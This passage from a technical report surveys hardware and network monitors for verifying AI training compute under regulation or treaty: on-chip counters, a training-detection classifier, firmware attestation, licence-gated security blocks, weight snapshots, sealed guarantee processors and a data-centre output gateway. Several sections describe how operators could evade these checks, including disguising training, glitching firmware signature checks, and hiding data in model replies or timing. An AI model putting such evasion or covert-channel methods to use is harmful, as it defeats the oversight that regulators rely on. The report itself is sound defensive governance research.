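In the last case, the memory maker would sell the part that contains the controller, for the first time in any of these accelerators. Some proposals for monitors in HBM depend on circuits in this position. But the company that sells the stack need not have designed the controller, so a regulator might not gain an independent company to work with. For example, a cloud company could specify the circuit, Marvell could design it, TSMC could make the die, and SK hynix could assemble and sell the stack. A verifier would have to find out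 which of them could change the circuit without the others noticing.

Customisation also makes independent checking harder. An inspector who understands the standard HBM connection can apply that knowledge to every accelerator that uses the standard. If each cloud company orders its own version, inspectors will need a separate design document for each, and the company they are inspecting may own that document.

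## Monitoring inside the accelerator package

Most of the traffic in AI training stays inside the accelerator's package. An outsider who opened the package to attach a probe would probably ruin the chip, so only a component built into the package can monitor this traffic. The candidates are the performance counters that chips already have, the small management processors on the die, new security circuits spread across the die, and the HBM stacks.

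### Why bytes do not measure arithmetic

According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 already has counters for FLOPs, instructions, memory accesses, NVLink and PCIe traffic, and power. The memory-access counter is the closest modern equivalent of a monitor in the northbridge, but a regulator could not use it alone to work out how much computing a chip had done.

Suppose a GPU multiplies two matrices, each with n rows and n columns. Each of the n² numbers in the result takes n multiplications and about n additions, so the whole job takes 2n³ FLOP. If a number takes 2 bytes, a matrix takes 2n² bytes. The GPU has to read two matrices and write one, so it moves at least 6n² bytes. The ratio is

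2n³ / 6n² = n / 3 FLOP per byte

Now suppose the GPU multiplies one matrix by a single vector, a list of n numbers. This takes only 2n² FLOP, but the GPU still has to read the whole matrix, which is 2n² bytes, so it does about 1 FLOP per byte.

| Operation at n = 8,192 | FLOP | Bytes moved | FLOP per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix times matrix | 1.1 trillion | 403 million | About 2,730 |
| Matrix times vector | 134 million | 134 million | About 1 |

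A reading of 403 MB on a traffic counter could therefore correspond to 1.1 trillion FLOP or only 0.4 billion. The higher figure assumes that the GPU fetches each number only once. In practice it fetches some numbers several times, because each of these matrices takes up 134 MB and the H100's largest cache holds 50 MB. How often it does so depends on how well the programmer has arranged the work.

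The same thing happens in training. In the earlier example of a 3-billion-parameter model, each GPU did 7.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per step and moved at least 102 GB, so it did at most about 725 FLOP per byte. If the developer gave each GPU 8,192 tokens per step instead of 4,096, the arithmetic would double, but the 102 GB of weights, gradients and averages would stay the same.

It is better to count the arithmetic directly. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, cite analyses that put matrix multiplication at over 90% of the FLOPs in large language models. GPUs do this work on special units called tensor cores. If Nₖ is the number of tensor-core instructions of type k, and wₖ is the FLOP that each one performs, the total is

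F = Σ wₖ · Nₖ

The sum of F over all the chips in a training run would replace the developer's estimates of running time and utilisation. Someone would still have to decide which operations count towards the legal threshold.

The ratio of F to memory traffic is evidence about the type of work. Generating text for one user requires reading all the model's weights for every token, at about 1 FLOP per byte, while training usually reaches hundreds. Serving many users at once or processing a long prompt also raises the ratio, because each weight is reused many times, so a high ratio alone is not proof of training.

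### A classifier for hidden training

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested how well a monitor could recognise training from nine basic readings taken once a second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. Every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 supplies these readings without slowing down. Reading more detailed counters can slow the workload greatly. An earlier system called WAVE, which read them through a debugging tool, added 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time.

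The researchers recorded 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, and the rest were inference or other work such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They then fitted a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, to separate training from everything else.

They also took the evader's role. Over five rounds they invented ways to disguise training, and after each round they retrained the classifier on the new tricks. Some disguises left the GPU idle at intervals, lowered its clock speed or imitated mining. Others mixed a few training steps with many inference steps. In the last round the evader had a copy of the classifier. One trick placed four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second windows, so that training took up less than half of each window. Another ran the copy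 live and trained only while the copy estimated the probability of training at below 30%.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| New runs from the whole collection | 98.2% classified correctly |
| A GPU model the classifier had never met | Over 99% correct for each of the nine |
| Training on several GPUs with an unfamiliar disguise | At least 99.6% detected |
| Evader with a copy of the classifier, before retraining | As little as 6% detected |
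| The same evader after retraining, with a trick the classifier had not met | 43–87% detected |

The results are good because training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, and correspondingly more energy. The backward pass, which only training needs, takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. A developer can spread this work out but cannot avoid it.

Spreading the training out takes more time or more chips. If only one step in ten is training, the developer needs about ten times as many chips to finish on schedule. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that hidden training would be uneconomic at the largest scale. That seems right for a developer that has to run pointless inference as cover. But a company with millions of users would lose much less, because it has plenty of real inference to hide training in.

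The largest test also used only eight GPUs in one server, so the method's performance on a cluster of thousands is unknown. The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of samples from workloads other than training. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs doing only inference would have about 3,000 false alarms at any moment, although a regulator could reduce that number by raising the threshold or waiting for repeated alarms. The paper attributes some of the success on several GPUs to patterns in NVLink traffic, but none of the nine readings measures NVLink, so the classifier could only have detected those patterns indirectly.

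The classifier gives only a yes or no, and a regulator would still need a count of operations. Nvidia's utilisation reading does not provide one, because it measures the share of time in which any program was running on the GPU. It can be 100% while the chip does only a third of the arithmetic it could.

The biggest problem with on-chip readings is that they could be forged. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), which tests a current probe instead, says their main weakness, apart from accuracy, is that the operator's own software collects them. This matters little when a cloud company monitors a tenant, because the company controls the software that reads the counters. When the owner is the suspect, Rahman and Tajdari say the hardware must protect the readings, sign them together with a fresh random number, and attest the monitoring software. Nvidia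 would also have to keep the necessary readings available in confidential mode, which now switches off the performance counters.

Counters should keep working fairly well after a redesign. Nvidia has supplied the nine readings through a decade of new layouts, and a classifier trained on eight GPU models worked on the ninth. The training data had to be varied, though, as classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU often got less than half of the data-centre samples right. A FLOP counter would need new values of wₖ whenever the tensor cores gained a new instruction or number format.

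### Timing tests without trusted hardware

Monfared and colleagues assume that the owner may control everything, including the GPU's firmware, and could therefore reset or forge any counter. Their verifier sends the GPU a task and times the answer. The tasks they tried were hash puzzles, long calculations that cannot run in parallel, matrix multiplications, and a memory test.

The matrix task works because checking a product takes much less computation than producing it. If the GPU returns C as the product A · B, the verifier picks a random vector r and compares A · (B · r) with C · r. Each round of this check takes three matrix-vector products, or 6n² FLOP, instead of the 2n³ needed to compute the full product. At n = 8,192, that is about 2,730 times less computation. A wrong answer has at most a 1 in 2 chance of passing one round, and so at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing the five rounds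 that the researchers used.

The memory test goes like this:

1. The verifier puts a large block of random data in the GPU's memory. The owner cannot compress it.
2. At a random moment, the verifier sends a fresh random number.
3. The GPU computes a hash that depends on the number and on data from all over the block.
4. The verifier checks the answer and how long it took.

If the owner has moved the block elsewhere to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it back. An H100 can read 60 GB from its own HBM in about 0.02 seconds, but fetching that much over PCIe takes about 0.9 seconds. The owner could cut this to about 0.13 seconds by keeping the block in a neighbouring GPU and fetching it over NVLink.

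A verifier could use this method during an agreed pause in training, by filling nearly all the memory of every chip so that no model would fit. It is much less useful when the chips are allowed to do other work. In tests on an Nvidia T4, an older GPU, hash puzzles took longer when a language model was also running, and longer still with a bigger model. But permitted inference slows a GPU for the same reason as secret training, so a verifier couldn't tell them apart from the delay alone. The owner could also send the task to an idle GPU of the same type. Monfared and colleagues present their measurements as rough indicators, not proofs.

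Integration helps the memory test, which depends on local memory being much faster than anything outside the package. HBM was about 6.7 times as fast as NVLink on the H100 and is more than 12 times as fast on Rubin, counting NVLink's bandwidth in one direction because fetching data uses only one.

### Management processors on the die

Nvidia's GPUs may already contain a way to protect the counters. Each GPU reportedly has 10 to 40 small processors on the die for chip management, security and similar jobs. One of these, the GPU System Processor, has access to everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers, according to Petrie and Aarne. With suitable firmware, it could report usage as follows.

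1. When the GPU starts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware. It also refuses versions older than a number in protected memory, so the owner cannot go back to firmware without the monitor.
2. The firmware reads the counters at intervals and keeps running totals.
3. The verifier sends a random number, and the firmware signs it together with the totals.
4. Software on the host forwards the report. The owner can withhold it but cannot change it without invalidating the signature.

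Firmware on a management processor inside the package would have excellent coverage, and it could combine FLOPs, memory traffic and power, which would make the measurements easier to interpret. But a small processor cannot examine 3,000 GB of data a second. Intel's Management Engine, which had a similar position, needed 4.9 seconds to send out 64 KB. Management processors are therefore better suited to reading counters and starting other checks than to inspecting memory themselves.

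The signature check is a weak point. Petrie and Aarne describe attacks in which someone disturbs the chip's supply voltage at the right moment, so that the check passes when it should fail. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a simpler trick, leaving the old firmware in place until shortly before an inspection. To prevent this, chips would have to attest their firmware version earlier. Shavit also considers whether the chipmaker and the owner might collude to put a back door in the firmware. An outsider would find this hard to rule out, because the design is secret and only the manufacturer can sign the code.

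CNAS wanted every data-centre AI chip to have a hardened security module that would enforce up-to-date firmware and operating licences. It found that current chips already had some of the necessary parts.

Nvidia can move or merge these processors at any time, and would then have to adapt the monitoring firmware. It will probably keep similar processors because it needs them to run its own chips. Intel likewise kept the Management Engine through several moves. However, a processor that remains may lose access to what it used to monitor. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* lists moving the memory controller off the accelerator among the changes associated with custom HBM. If the controller moves to the HBM base die, firmware on the GPU can report only the counts that the base die supplies.

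### Security blocks spread over the die

An attacker needs to defeat only one target if the chip relies on a single security module. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes thousands of small, independent security blocks. Each block controls a simple but essential piece of the chip, such as an adder or a switch that routes data left or right, and stops that piece from working unless the block has recently received a licence.

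1. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, that it will use only once.
2. The chip collects the nonces from its blocks and sends them, usually through the owner, to the authority that issues licences.
3. If the authority approves, it signs each nonce with its private key. The signature is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit.
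5. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation that the block controls. At zero, the block stops working.

An old licence cannot be reused because it is tied to an old nonce. A thief who reads the key in the block cannot forge a licence, because a public key only verifies signatures.

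The circuit that checks signatures takes up most of the block. A compact version needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the share is

10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block is too few. Someone with physical access to the chip can measure its power use or disturb its voltage, and in smartcards and payment terminals the protections against this take a lot of extra circuitry. But even if these protections made each block four times as large, 10,000 blocks would take up only 2% of the chip, and the designer could use fewer. The doubt is therefore more about how much design work the blocks need than about whether they fit.

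The main advantage is the number of blocks. An attacker with a focused ion beam, a tool that can edit circuits on a chip, would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic next to them, and then repeat the work on each additional chip. The attacker may look for an easier way, such as writing programs that use only the parts of the chip without blocks. To prevent this, Petrie proposes auditing the layout to make sure that several blocks control every route. Auditors would also have to take apart a sample of finished chips to check whether anyone had changed the design at the factory.

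The authority's private key is a more obvious target. Anyone who stole it could license every chip that relies on it, and if someone destroyed all the copies, those chips would stop for good. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches, and requiring several parties to sign together. An authority that licensed a million chips twice a day, with 10,000 blocks on each, would also have to issue about 230,000 signatures per second from a closely guarded key store.

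Ansari classifies this design as a form of on-chip metering, but it would be a poor meter. A block in a data switch counts the packets it routes, not FLOPs, and it loses its allowance when the power goes off. The authority knows how many licences it has issued, so it can set an upper limit on the work a chip has done without relying on the owner's reports, but it would not know what the work was for.

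A block can control almost any simple function, so the idea does not depend on a particular layout. But every new chip would need its own blocks and a new audit. If a designer moved arithmetic to another die, that die would need blocks too. Otherwise, the owner could compute there without a licence. Petrie already suggests putting some blocks in the logic layers of HBM stacks.

### Snapshots of the weights

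Counters and licences can limit how much a chip does, but they give little information about which model it is training. In 2023 Shavit proposed recording evidence of the model itself. At random moments, about once every ten days, firmware would briefly freeze the chip and copy the model's weights from HBM to the owner's storage. It would also compute a hash of the weights and store the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to. An inspector could later ask the owner for the weights and check that they match the hash. If the timing were predictable, the owner could swap in harmless weights just before each copy.

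Inspectors would not need to visit every chip. Suppose a training run uses H FLOP over T days. The owner has C chips that can each do a FLOP per day, and each makes f snapshots a day on average. If inspectors come every t days, the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run is

q = H / (a · T · C) · (1 − e^(−f · t))

The first part is the share of the owner's chips that took part, and the second is the chance that such a chip made at least one snapshot since the last visit. To find evidence with probability p, the inspectors must check this many chips over the whole run:

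s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

One of Shavit's examples is a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. It would occupy 314 H100s for a year at full speed. If the owner has 100,000 H100s and inspections take place every 30 days, q is about 0.3%, and inspectors must check 771 chips during the year for a 90% chance of success. If the owner has 1,000 chips, seven are enough. Snapshots taken before the run passes the limit don't prove a violation, so the calculation applies to a run that continues for another 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP after passing it.

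Freezing one chip to take a snapshot can hold up all the others in the job. A job on 100,000 chips would have about 10,000 snapshots a day. Copying all 80 GB of an H100's memory over PCIe takes 1.25 seconds, so the job could lose up to three and a half hours a day, or 14% of its time. If the firmware copied only the weights, and these took 6 GB per chip, the loss would be about 1%.

The firmware therefore has to know where the weights are, and different programs put them in different places. Shavit suggests storing the program along with the memory that supposedly holds the weights, so that inspectors can later check whether it does. Alternatively, a server that the verifier trusts could approve each program before it runs.

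A hash also doesn't show how the weights were produced. The developer would have to supply a record of the training data, settings and intermediate weights, and show that this training produces the weights in the snapshot. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* develops the idea into partial re-execution, in which the verifier repeats randomly chosen pieces. The rules must also stop a developer from presenting pieces of different runs as one run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that the re-running needs a data centre that both sides trust, which they consider a demanding requirement.

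Shavit found no reliable way for a chip to distinguish training from other work, such as a climate simulation, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt from snapshots. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier partly addresses this problem, because a regulator could use it on the exempt chips and require snapshots from any that appeared to be training.

Snapshots depend on firmware that can interrupt the chip and read its memory. A new layout would not necessarily stop them from working, but a new way of dividing models among chips could, because the inspector has to recognise the piece of the model that was on each chip. If designers start keeping more of the weights in memory on the compute die, the firmware will have to copy that memory too.

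### Monitors in the HBM stacks

Petrie and Aarne also consider putting the monitor in the memory. Samsung and SK hynix are trying to add small processors to HBM so that some calculations can be done without data leaving the stack. Such a processor could take snapshots, or repeat a sample of the accelerator's calculations to check whether the accelerator is working as claimed. The test for matrix products would suit it well because it needs little computation. All leading accelerators use HBM, which is simpler than most other parts and varies less from one accelerator to another.

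The closest design for ordinary processors signs pages of main memory inside the processor's package. *Secure, Consistent, and High-Performance Memory Snapshotting* (Cox, Yan and colleagues, 2018) describes a version with a memory controller that lets the machine keep running during a snapshot. If a program is about to change a page that the snapshot has not reached yet, the controller saves the old contents first, so all the pages come from the same instant. The additions take less than 1% of the chip's area, though the researchers tested them only in emulation and simulation.

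This would be harder during training, which changes nearly everything at every step. In the 3-billion-parameter example, a step takes about 0.15 seconds and rewrites all 48 GB of weights, gradients and averages. The controller would have to save almost all 48 GB at once, but an H100 has only 32 GB left, which must also hold the intermediate results. Saving just the 6 GB of weights might be possible.

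A monitor in the stack also cannot count FLOPs, because it handles only bytes. Accelerators normally spread neighbouring addresses over several stacks to use all the stacks at once, so each monitor would hold only scattered pieces of the weights. The verifier would need the accelerator's address map to put the pieces together, as with monitors in ordinary memory modules.

The stack also couldn't be used to inspect weights if the accelerator encrypted its HBM traffic. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting this traffic would take computing power equal to about 11% of an H100's, compared with 3% for NVLink and 0.5% for PCIe. A method that needed less computing power could make HBM encryption more attractive.

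If the memory controller moved into a custom base die, a monitor there could read plain requests, so further integration could make the base die a better place for a monitor. But custom stacks would also vary more, which would make a monitor there somewhat less appealing.

### How close these designs are to use

In April 2026, Ansari rated how ready such mechanisms are. "Currently deployable" means that working prototypes or products exist, "near-term" means that only engineering remains, and "requires R&D" means that the idea is plausible but nobody has built a working prototype.

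| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Workload classification with a cooperative operator | Currently deployable |
| Workload classification that resists evasion | Near-term |
| On-chip compute metering | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training, including Shavit's snapshots | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches in hardware | Requires R&D |

Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari have since done so, but they assume the owner cannot forge the readings. The label "near-term" therefore still seems fair for a monitor that has to work even when the owner tries to defeat it.

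Metering is rated low even though the H100 already counts FLOPs because, according to Ansari, engineers designed those counters for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware. Ansari would use the counters for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and a guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure for international agreements. A treaty would most need metering, proof of training and off-switches, and all three still lack prototypes. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors with access to data centres can often make up for the lack of such technology.

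## Monitoring at the network boundary

Accelerators in a large training run have to exchange data, which leaves the package in transit. A monitor outside the package can be a separate part from another company, so outsiders can check it more easily than a circuit inside a GPU. But most HBM traffic never reaches such a monitor, so evidence of what the accelerator is doing has to come largely from its inputs and outputs. Proposals range from a device beside each accelerator to a gateway for a whole data centre.

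### The flexHEG design

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, proposed sealing each accelerator and its memory in a tamper-proof case with a second, simpler processor. Everything going in or out of the accelerator would pass through this processor, which could read, encrypt or block it. They called the design a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, because the parties to an agreement could change the rules later. Petrie and Aarne developed it further in 2025. Their version has three main parts:

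- The guarantee processor checks the accelerator's work against the rules. It can sign a certificate that a job complied without revealing the developer's code or data, and it accepts new rules only if enough of the parties have signed them.
- The interlock is the component on the data path. It gives the guarantee processor access to the traffic and lets it stop data that break a rule.
- The secure enclosure protects the other parts from physical tampering.

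Petrie and colleagues preferred a separate chip because outsiders could audit it without seeing the accelerator's secret design, and because the same chip could work with several accelerators. The drawback is that someone could divert accelerators before the separate chip is installed. A chipmaker could prevent this by pairing the two cryptographically, so that the accelerator does not run without the chip.

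The guarantee processor can be fairly small. A Blackwell GPU has 192 main computing blocks, so rechecking all the work of one block would take about 0.5% of the GPU's computing power. To let others check the processor independently, Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing its design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority's answer. Ansari objects that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure. Majority voting would help against a back door in one of the chips, but much less against someone who gets through the enclosure and reaches all three.

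For verification, it is enough that the enclosure shows when someone has tampered with it, because inspectors can examine it later. Enforcement needs an enclosure that responds to tampering by disabling the accelerator immediately, since a government that openly breaks an agreement will not mind leaving evidence. For example, a fine wire mesh in the walls changes its electrical properties when someone drills through it, and charged capacitors can then send a destructive voltage through the chip.

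IBM and Private Machines already sell cryptographic processors in enclosures of this kind, but AI chips produce much more heat. Petrie and colleagues calculated that conducting 700 watts from a large GPU die through 2 cm of copper would make the die 42 °C hotter than the outside. Nvidia's B200 produces up to 1,200 watts, which would raise the difference to about 73 °C over the same area. Designers would probably have to run cooling liquid through the wall instead. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably break the best current enclosures, though nobody knows what it would cost per device.

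### Four places for the interlock

The interlock could be a block on the accelerator die, a chiplet next to the die, part of the HBM, or a separate relay or switch outside the package. The closer it is to the die, the more data it has to handle. Encrypting the data so that no one can read or change it on the way to the next interlock also takes more computing power on a faster link.

Petrie and Aarne estimate about 50 operations per byte for the encryption and another 25 for a check that nobody has altered the data. An H100 can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so for a link that carries B bytes per second the share of its computing power is

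75 · B / (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

| Link on an H100 | Peak rate | Time to pass 64 bytes | Share of computing power for encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 3,000 GB/s | 0.02 ns | 11.4% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 0.07 ns | 3.4% |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 0.5 ns | 0.5% |

(The formula printed for PCIe in their report repeats the HBM bandwidth by mistake, but the 0.5% given as its result is right for 128 GB/s.)

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that an extra cost of 1–2% is acceptable in ordinary circumstances, and 5% if regulations require it. If computing power is a fair measure of cost, PCIe encryption would be acceptable in both cases, NVLink encryption only if regulations require it, and HBM encryption in neither. Dedicated circuits would encrypt data more efficiently, and network cards already have them.

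There is also very little room near the die, and the layout affects how long each memory read takes. An interlock there would need frequent redesigns. Rubin's HBM is more than six times as fast as the H100's, so an interlock built for the H100's memory would have been far too slow two generations later.

If the interlock cannot encrypt everything, it can authenticate a random sample of the data blocks. If the receivers check 1% of blocks and an attacker has altered 460, the chance that the attacker goes undetected is 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or about 1%. But sampling does not keep the data secret, and an attacker who needs to change only a few blocks would probably go undetected.

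### The NIC and the management module

Petrie and Aarne favour the NIC, mainly because other companies could supply it. Amazon already fits its own NICs in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, and its Nitro system uses them to keep customers' virtual machines apart. Modern NICs have programmable processors and encryption circuits that handle 800 gigabits per second. They can also read HBM by DMA, except in Nvidia's confidential mode.

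The other reason is time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work. They think deployment could happen in two to four years if retrofitting existing machines is straightforward.

They also consider the Datacenter Secure Control Module, a standard plug-in board for managing a server. An operator can replace it without replacing the motherboard.

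| | NIC | Management module |
|---|---|---|
| Position | On the main path between servers or racks | Off the main data path |
| Data available | Network traffic, and possibly HBM by DMA | Power use, and possibly HBM by DMA |
| Replacement | Possible, but a poor one would slow training | Easier, with little effect on speed |
| Main weakness | Misses traffic on other links | An attacker can more easily give it false data |

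The management module has the same routing problem as the plug-in monitoring cards. The module may still be a good first step for domestic regulation, where the operator is less likely to attack it. For a treaty, monitoring at the NIC seems worth the extra trouble because the NIC is on the data path.

A NIC is not a complete interlock, though. Petrie and Aarne describe the interlock as the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator. In the 72-GPU racks, each GPU also has NVLink connections, and the servers connect to two other networks, one for storage and the internet and one for maintenance. A developer could move data over any of these without using the monitored NIC. The enclosure would have to seal these other links, or they would need monitors too.

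Large cloud companies have also built their own network protocols and encryption hardware, which would be costly to replace. Ansari points out that nobody has published an estimate of how much performance an accelerator would lose if all its traffic had to pass through a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne try to limit the loss by having ordinary NIC circuits move the data while the guarantee processor controls the encryption keys and reads a small part of the traffic from a buffer.

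### Forming an encrypted cluster

Guarantee processors control the keys, so they can determine which accelerators can work together. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, a node is a guarantee processor and the one or more accelerators behind it.

1. The developer declares which nodes will send data to which.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the declaration and lists the nodes to which it has to send data.
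3. It gets their public keys from a stored table or from an outside authority. The authority can refuse, or set a limit on time or bandwidth.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the encryption circuits for outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each receiver's public key and sends it.
6. The receivers decrypt the session key, check that the sender has approval if the rules require it, and load the key into their circuits for incoming data.

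An undeclared GPU could not join the run over the encrypted links because it would lack the keys. The authority could also limit cluster size. Petrie and colleagues suggested such a limit as a permanent minimum rule that an owner could always return to if later rules became too restrictive.

Each sender uses one key for all its receivers, because AI programs often send the same data to many places. If 1,152 nodes all communicated with one another, they would need 1,152 keys instead of about 1.3 million. But an attacker who breaks into one node gets the keys of every node that sends data to it, and can read or forge their messages.

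Network switches that sum gradients also have to be flexHEG nodes, because they must decrypt the gradients before summing them. This brings another supplier into the system or gives Nvidia another part of it.

The authority would know which accelerators worked together but not how much computing went into a model. A developer could describe one long training run as several short, unrelated ones.

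### Counting FLOP over many accelerators

To prevent this, Petrie and colleagues proposed attaching a receipt for the computation to every intermediate result. Petrie and Aarne turned this into a protocol. It assumes that each interlock has a count of the FLOP its own accelerator has done, for example from the accelerator's performance counters.

1. The operator switches every accelerator off and on again to clear its memory.
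2. Each interlock gives itself a new session number and sets its count to zero.
3. When an accelerator sends data, its interlock puts its whole log in front of them. The log has a separate count for every accelerator whose work could have influenced the data.
4. The receiving interlock adds any accelerators that are missing from its own log. Where both logs have a count for the same accelerator, it keeps the higher one.

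If L(s) is the receiver's count for accelerator s and L′(s) is the count that arrives with the data, the update and the total F are

L(s) ← max(L(s), L′(s))

F = Σ L(s)

The separate counts prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back.

| Event | With a single running total | With separate counts |
|---|---|---|
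| A sends its result to B | 2,000 | A: 2,000 |
| B sends its result to A | 3,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| A combines this with its own count | 5,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

The true total is 3,000. With a single total, A would count its own 2,000 FLOP twice.

Each entry takes 28 bytes, so the log for a million accelerators is about 28 MB. In the earlier example of a 3-billion-parameter model on 1,152 GPUs, the log would be 32 KB, while each GPU sends 1.5 GB of gradients over the network at every step. The protocol should therefore add very little traffic. An accelerator may keep computing while it sends a long message, so the log has to include an allowance for that work, and the interlock stops the message if the accelerator exceeds the allowance.

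A developer might try to cheat by saving a model just below the limit and loading it into a new cluster as ordinary data. To guard against this, the interlock would record a hash of all incoming data so that an auditor could later confirm what the data were. Alternatively, the rules could require large files to wait before use. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a wait of three months, a developer who wanted 10²⁷ FLOP would need ten runs with nine waits between them, for a total delay of 27 months.

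The log gives an upper limit on the computation that could have influenced a result, which is not quite the figure EU law uses. If an accelerator runs an evaluation and later sends gradients, the log includes the evaluation, which need not count under the law. If an accelerator generates synthetic data that are discarded and never sends anything to the training cluster, the log can miss that computation, which can count. A regulator could remove the mismatch by changing the legal definition, which would probably be easier than making the hardware identify the purpose of each job.

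The protocol also depends on accurate local counts. If a GPU's firmware gives its interlock a false number, the interlocks will copy that number through the whole cluster. So the protocol solves the problem of adding up counts from many chips, but a regulator would still need a reliable counter in each one.

### A gateway for the whole data centre

A monitor can also be much further from the accelerators. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a Secure Gateway Device for every link between a data centre and the outside world, to stop a prover from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work. They intended it for data centres that run finished models for customers.

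When a model's reply leaves the data centre, the gateway handles it as follows.

1. The prover and the verifier have each supplied a random number generator. Each generator commits to a number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two, so neither party can choose the result.
2. The gateway uses these random numbers to overwrite parts of the packet where the sender could hide a message, such as the port number. It sets unused bits to zero.
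3. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing cannot carry a message either.
4. It computes a hash of the contents of a group of packets and sends the hash to the verifier over a separate optical fibre.
5. A passive splitter on this fibre gives the prover a copy of the signal, which the prover can use to check that the verifier gets only correct hashes.

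The prover has to keep the full data. Later, the verifier chooses some of the hashes at random, and the prover sends the matching prompts and replies to a separate facility that both sides accept. The facility repeats the computation and checks that it produces the same hashes, without showing the contents to the verifier.

Each side can use optical splitters to check the other's equipment, so neither has to trust any one processor. This solves the problem of independent checking better than any monitor inside the accelerator, because the verifier does not need Nvidia's keys and the prover does not need to install a chip that a rival government may have designed.

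Random challenges work well against regular misreporting. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.001 and k = 3,200, this is 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96%. The result does not depend on the total number of records, so a larger data centre does not need more checks to detect the same rate of cheating.

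A single theft is much harder to find. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 GPUs could send out up to 1,260 petabytes in a year, assuming it sends every token separately in a 200-byte message. If the prover sent out one stolen or undeclared 1 TB model disguised as replies, only about one record in 1.26 million would be false. The verifier would need about four million challenges for a 96% chance of finding one. More efficient messages would reduce the total and make the theft easier to find, but the verifier should still search all the stored replies for anything unusual.

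Storage is not a serious obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that hard disks for 1,260 petabytes would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The hashes would take up to 200 petabytes if the gateway hashed every packet separately, and a hundredth of that if it hashed 100 packets together. Hashing packets in larger groups also protects the prover, because a verifier with a hash of each token could try all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a typical model's vocabulary and read the replies.

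### What the gateway could miss

Cankaya and colleagues regard hidden messages in the model's own replies as the largest remaining leak. Because of small rounding differences, repeating a computation does not always produce the same tokens, so the verifier has to tolerate some mismatches. A prover can use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, this amounts to 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a 1 TB model in under three days. This is the worst case, in which every GPU produces replies and every reply carries hidden data. Software that makes the computation exactly repeatable could close most of this leak, and DeepSeek has published such software for its own models.

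Nobody has yet built the complete gateway and tested it against attacks. The researchers have only simulated it in software, at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Companies already sell hardware that does some of the gateway's jobs at full speed, so closing the gap may be mostly an engineering problem.

Monitoring at the network boundary also works only if no data can leave by another route. An operator could hide a radio transmitter or send signals through the power lines, so somebody has to supervise the site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty that would provide this supervision. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, and inspectors would at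 first have continuous physical access to the chips.

Inspectors have more support than network monitors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only four include monitoring devices outside the chip.

A more basic limit is that the gateway catches results leaving the data centre, not the computation that produced them. A developer could train a forbidden model inside, and the gateway would record nothing unusual until the developer tried to use it. Serving the model to customers would be risky, because its replies would not match those of the declared model. But some valuable results, such as the answer to a research question, might fit in a few hundred bytes. The prover could send that much by faking hardware failures, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate could carry about 1,000 bits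 a day.

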